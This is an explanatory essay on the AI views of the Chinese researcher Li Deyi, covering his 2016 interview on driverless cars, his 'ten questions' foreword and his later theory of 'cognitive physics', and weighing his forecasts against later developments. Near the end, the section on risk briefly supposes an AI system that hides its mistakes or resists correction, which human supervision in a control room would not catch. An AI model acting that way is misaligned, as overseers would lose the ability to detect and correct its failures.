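Li's fullest public statement as president was a long interview in December 2016, seven months before the State Council issued its AI plan. Hao Sisi talked to him for two hours about AI, driverless cars, his family and the Communist Party's campaign against corruption. A provincial news site carried the interview but was probably not its first publisher. The questions about corruption suggest that Hao was writing for the website of the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party body that investigates officials. If the intended readers were officials, that would also help explain why Li started from the basics and quoted Xi Jinping so often.

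### The case for awe

Li called 2016 the first year of AI and said the following fifteen to twenty years would be the age of AI. He knew the field was already sixty years old, so by "first year" he presumably meant the year AI began to matter to people outside the field. He said that the Industrial Revolution had freed people from physical labour, information technology had connected the world, and AI would free people from mental labour. He attributed recent progress to big data, cloud computing and neural networks.

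Hao asked why Li thought people should feel "awe" towards AI. Li replied that many people wrongly expected little to change for decades. His main reason was that nobody can copy human intelligence. The child of a great English scholar still has to memorise English words one by one, but once one machine recognises speech with 97 per cent accuracy, every machine can in principle do the same. Li thought copying at no cost, together with continuous improvement, gave machines a very large advantage over people.

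He illustrated this with his driving brain, which includes a memory of the roads. A taxi driver who knows Beijing well would need at least two years to learn Tianjin equally well. Li said he could replace the driving brain's memory and have a car that knew Tianjin in perhaps two days. The same car could then learn Chongqing, Chicago or New York. The advantage grows with the number of cars because they could all share one memory, whereas a thousand drivers moving to Tianjin would together spend two thousand years of working life learning the city.

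The comparison slightly overstates the machine's advantage. Somebody first has to build the Tianjin memory by driving and mapping the streets, then update it whenever the roads change, and Li's two days seem to cover only the exchange. Each copy also needs its own hardware and electricity. A more serious problem is that mistakes can be copied as easily as skills. If one taxi driver misjudges a junction, the others may not, but a fault in a shared driving brain would affect every car at once. Li did not discuss this in the interview.

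Li also overstated how much AlphaGo depended on human teachers when he explained its victory over Lee Sedol to his readers. He said that human players had taught the program to play Go, and that it had advanced from version 13 to version 18 by playing the professional Fan Hui. AlphaGo did learn from human games at first, but it also improved by playing against itself. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play alone and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

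### Humans as lead dancers

Li did not expect machines to overtake people in everything. He said that would require an artificial brain built from DNA or other biological material, and that brain science offered no concrete way to make one. Machines could do well in particular fields, but people would still have to formalize the knowledge of each field. He expected people to become the creators, managers and users of robots, and said the two would dance together, with humans leading.

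Li predicted that a farmer who once walked behind an ox would sit in a control room and watch a hundred driverless tractors, stepping in when one had trouble. He said that tractors guided by China's BeiDou satellites were already ploughing in Xinjiang and the far north-east. He also said that a machine that had studied 500 examination papers marked by experts could mark hundreds of thousands more. Other machines would draft legal documents as well as a lawyer, or diagnose illness as well as a doctor but without getting tired.

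Li also suggested using AI in the Party's anti-corruption work. Investigators could enter case files, details of suspects and earlier cases into a computer, which would match them to the disciplinary rules, make a preliminary judgement and point out what mattered. Such a system could help ruin an innocent person's career if it learned from unfair decisions. Li mentioned no safeguards against that, and Hao did not ask about any.

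Much of the interview resembles what other senior Chinese researchers were telling the public that year. In October 2016, the journal *科技导报* quoted Zheng Nanning, then president of the Chinese Association of Automation, as predicting that AI would affect human development more than any other technological revolution of the next thirty years. Li's doubts were common too. Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University had told *科技导报* that spring that the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, had not arrived. Deng thought that machines rivalled people at recognising images and speech, but that researchers were still struggling to give them human-like understanding, and that creativity would be harder still because it needs sudden insight. Li's argument about copying was more distinctive, though he was not the first to notice that software is easy to copy.

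### The driverless trials

Li's authority on driverless cars came from experience rather than from his post at CAAI. In 2012 his team ran a driverless car from Beijing to Tianjin eighteen times and wrote eighteen reports. The researchers counted how often the car stopped, the steering wheel turned and the brakes came on, and took the figures back for analysis. Li offered this as an example of the patience that science needs.

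Li was proudest of the car's equipment. Instead of an American 64-beam lidar, a costly roof-mounted sensor that maps the surroundings with lasers, it used simpler devices. He presented this as a lesson in self-reliance, a theme that officials liked. The choice also had engineering value, since a system that works with cheap sensors is easier to sell.

The trials took place on an expressway, which has no crossings or pedestrians, and Li gave no figure for how often a person had to take over. The trials therefore show that the car could handle a long journey on a fairly simple road, but not how safely it would have driven through a city. The team later drove between Zhengzhou and Kaifeng, and the World Robot Conference credits the driving brain with successful runs on real roads in cars and buses.

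When Hao asked how far off the age of intelligent driving was, Li said it had already come. His modest examples included automatic parking, airport shuttles, vehicles on fixed routes in ports, and a driverless bus he was developing with the manufacturer Yutong to carry workers around its factory in Zhengzhou. He preferred the name "wheeled robot" for such vehicles because they could work in many places other than roads.

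### The forecasts ten years on

Li was right about the speed of progress when he warned against the belief that little would change for decades. As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI. The strongest models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. His warning was more specific than his forecast of an "age of AI," which is too vague to be proved wrong.

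He was also largely right about mental work. Language models mark essays, draft contracts and suggest diagnoses, often without first studying 500 marked papers. Physical work has changed more slowly. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several Chinese and American cities. Li had imagined households with ten robots, but few have even one that does general housework.

His prediction about the limits of machines has proved the least accurate. Li assumed that a machine could be good at many things only if it resembled a brain, and that otherwise each field would need its own system. Engineers instead trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and a single model learned to translate, write programs, prove theorems and answer medical questions without anyone building an artificial brain or formalising each subject by hand. Machines still do not surpass people in everything,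 but researchers now disagree about whether they will do so in a few years or a few decades.

Li's argument about copying was the better predictor of what followed. He had said that any skill one machine gains is available to all the others, and this is equally true when a machine has thousands of skills. He applied the argument to driving but not to intelligence in general, perhaps because he expected general intelligence to depend on progress in brain science.

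It is too early to judge the forecast about lead dancers. People still choose the goals of AI systems and answer for the results, but they leave more of the steps in between to the machine. A farmer watching a hundred tractors can see when one stops, but it is harder to notice a mistake in a long piece of research or a large program that nobody has read in full.

### The ten questions

Li later turned from forecasts to definitions. He signed "Ten Questions on the New Generation of AI", a one-page journal foreword, as honorary president, so he had already given up the presidency. The foreword probably appeared in the January 2020 issue of *CAAI Transactions on Intelligent Systems*, a journal of the association. The China University of Mining and Technology hosts a copy on the same website as Tang's *浅谈人工智能的下一个十年* (2020), an essay from that issue on the next decade of AI. If the date is right,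 Li had stepped down by January 2020, about six months before Dai Qionghai is known to have acted as president.

Li began with definitions that he presented as a basic consensus. He defined intelligence as the ability to learn and to explain and solve problems, and AI as an extension of human intelligence, separated from a living body. By his definition, general AI can handle different situations and all kinds of intellectual problems. It keeps learning and growing, and may become stronger than people in one or more fields.

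In 2016 he had described AI as a simulation of human consciousness and thought. The new definition leaves out consciousness, so a machine could be intelligent without being conscious. Li had also become more open to the possibility of machines with superhuman ability across several fields. He did not predict when general AI would arrive, but he no longer treated an artificial brain as necessary for it.

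Li's first question was how consciousness, emotion, wisdom and intelligence are related. Intelligence might contain consciousness and emotion, consciousness might contain intelligence, or they might only be associated. The answer matters for engineering because if intelligence needs emotion, a machine without feelings will sooner or later reach a limit. There may be no such limit if the two just happen to occur together in people.

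Li then asked whether general intelligence must also be strong. A Go program is strong, since it beats every human player, but it is not general. An ordinary adult has general intelligence without being better than other people at anything. Li's third question was whether AI could exist in something closer to brain tissue, since all its achievements so far had come from computers. He had found no way to follow this biological route in 2016.

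He then asked why a robot would learn at all. People study out of curiosity, ambition or fear of failure, and Li assumed that robots have no such feelings. Without a wish to be educated, would a robot have any goals for its learning? Today's language models are a partial answer, since engineers supply the goal, such as predicting the next word of a text or scoring well on a task, and the model improves without any evident desire to. It is less clear whether a machine could choose for itself what is worth learning. Li's next question, about where people's preferences and choices of attention come from, leads to the same problem.

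Li's most technical question was about language. Programming languages rest on mathematics, which people explain in ordinary language, and each is stricter and narrower than the one that explains it. Li asked how AI could then go the other way and capture ordinary language in mathematics or code. Language models largely avoid this difficulty by turning words into numbers and learning patterns from huge amounts of text, without a complete set of formal rules for Chinese or English. This works very well in practice, though a defender of Li's point could argue that predicting language does not formalise it.

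On creativity, Li asked how a machine could apply what it learns in one field to another, and whether it could write its own software. The answer to the second question is now fairly clearly yes, since AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, including code for building later models. Whether this counts as creativity depends on how much credit belongs to the people who set the task.

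Li asked three questions about the robot as a whole. He wanted to know how it could keep its knowledge up to date, what parts it needs at a minimum, and how information arises in those parts and passes between them. He also asked whether such a robot would face the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. Li linked the problem to how a robot "develops" through repairs and upgrades, but did not explain the connection. He may have meant that a machine that never stops learning has no natural end to its work.

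None of the ten questions is about safety. The one about motives comes closest, because a machine with its own goals might pursue ones its makers did not intend. Li did not discuss that risk, and treated motivation as something machines lack and may need.

### Machines as living things

By March 2023 Li had developed these ideas into a theory he called "cognitive physics", published in the journal *Intelligent Computing*. It draws on five works by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. According to Liu, in *Machine Intelligence and Humanity Benefit From “Spiral” of Mutual Learning*, Li based cognition on matter, energy, structure and time, which together make up "hard-structured ware". Information is "soft-structured ware", which expresses cognition. Li also counted the mind as soft-structured ware because it cannot exist without a physical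 carrier.

Lifeboat Foundation's *Machine intelligence and humanity benefit from ‘spiral’ of mutual learning* (2023) reports Li's view that machines can count as living things because, like people, they reduce entropy, or disorder, in their surroundings. The idea comes from Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?*, which explains how organisms stay orderly by drawing on order from outside. A plant, for instance, uses sunlight to build complex tissue from simple molecules.

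This definition of life is too broad. A refrigerator also creates order inside itself by using energy and releasing heat outside, and hardly anyone would call it alive. Li would need a further condition, such as the ability to learn, to distinguish a thinking machine from a refrigerator. The theory is also hard to reconcile with his earlier definition of AI as intelligence separated from a living body, unless "living" there meant only biological life.

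Li concluded that people and machines have different gifts and can learn from each other, so that people gain wisdom and machines gain intelligence. This view is more favourable to machines than the one from 2016, in which people led and robots followed. He later wrote an essay for *科技导报* on what he called the "brute-force thinking" of machines. In its abstract, he described such thinking as disruptive and discussed the fate of humanity in an age of intelligent creation. He proposed rethinking how people relate to one another, to society and to nature, and hoped to welcome a new form of civilisation.

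Li's subjects changed after he left the presidency. In 2016 he talked about industry, national competition and useful machines, and later he wrote about learning, life and the mind. Leaving the post may have given him more freedom, but the difference in audience explains at least as much, since readers of an official website want to know what AI will do for the country, while readers of a scientific journal may also be interested in Schrödinger.

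### Risk and human control

Li said little about risk in his known public statements. When he spoke of "awe" in 2016, he meant respect for the speed of machines, and he was arguing that AI should be taken seriously, not slowed down. He said that technical obstacles and ethical doubts had led to the field's past downturns. In the October 2016 remarks, Zheng blamed the downturn of the last century on the field's complete failure to reach its grand goals, which is closer to the usual history. CAAI's ethics committee began its work under Li, but Chen Xiaoping spoke for it in public.

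Li assumed that people would stay in charge. His examples were the driver who sits in an automated Beijing metro train in case of an emergency and the farmer in the control room. Both arrangements depend on a person who notices a failure in time and can still correct it. They suit machines that break down in obvious ways, but would help little against a system that hid its mistakes or resisted correction.

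Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has focused his public work on that second danger. In May 2023 he signed an international statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That July he told the United Nations Security Council that people had found no way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses, and had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. Zeng also writes about people and AI living together, which he and Li both hope for. Li tends to present coexistence as the likely result of mutual learning, whereas Zeng thinks people could fail to achieve it.

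Their temperaments and their work may both explain some of this difference. Li spent years developing self-driving cars, where accidents are the main danger and better engineering is the main remedy. Zeng studies brain-inspired AI as well as its ethics and governance.

### How far his views travelled

There is little evidence that Li changed what others thought about AI. News sites reprinted the 2016 interview, but they often reprint material from official outlets. Of his phrases, "driving brain", which also appears in the 2017 plan, is the one others are most likely to have adopted.

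The theory of cognitive physics reached general readers abroad through a press release that Liu wrote for *Intelligent Computing*, Li's own publisher. The American website Neuroscience News carried it, and the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, reposted part of it. It introduced Li only as a member of CAAI, so foreign readers could have mistaken his personal theory for the association's position. The reposts show that editors found the subject interesting, but there is little sign that other scientists tested the theory or argued against it, which would be better evidence of its influence on research.

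Readers looking for Li's recent views can also easily find those of his elder brother, Li Deren, by mistake. Li Deren is an expert on satellite mapping who won China's highest science prize for that work. Their cousin Li Dequn is also an academician, and 牛 profiles all three as "brothers" in *三兄弟全是院士！先祖的一句家训，影响了100多年* (2026). Li Deren, not Li Deyi, told students in July 2026 that people should not fear AI but must be cleverer than it, as 李思辉 and 唐瑞婕 report in *李德仁：人必须比人工智能更聪明* (2026). He warned that those who let AI make them lazy would grow more stupid while clever people grew cleverer.
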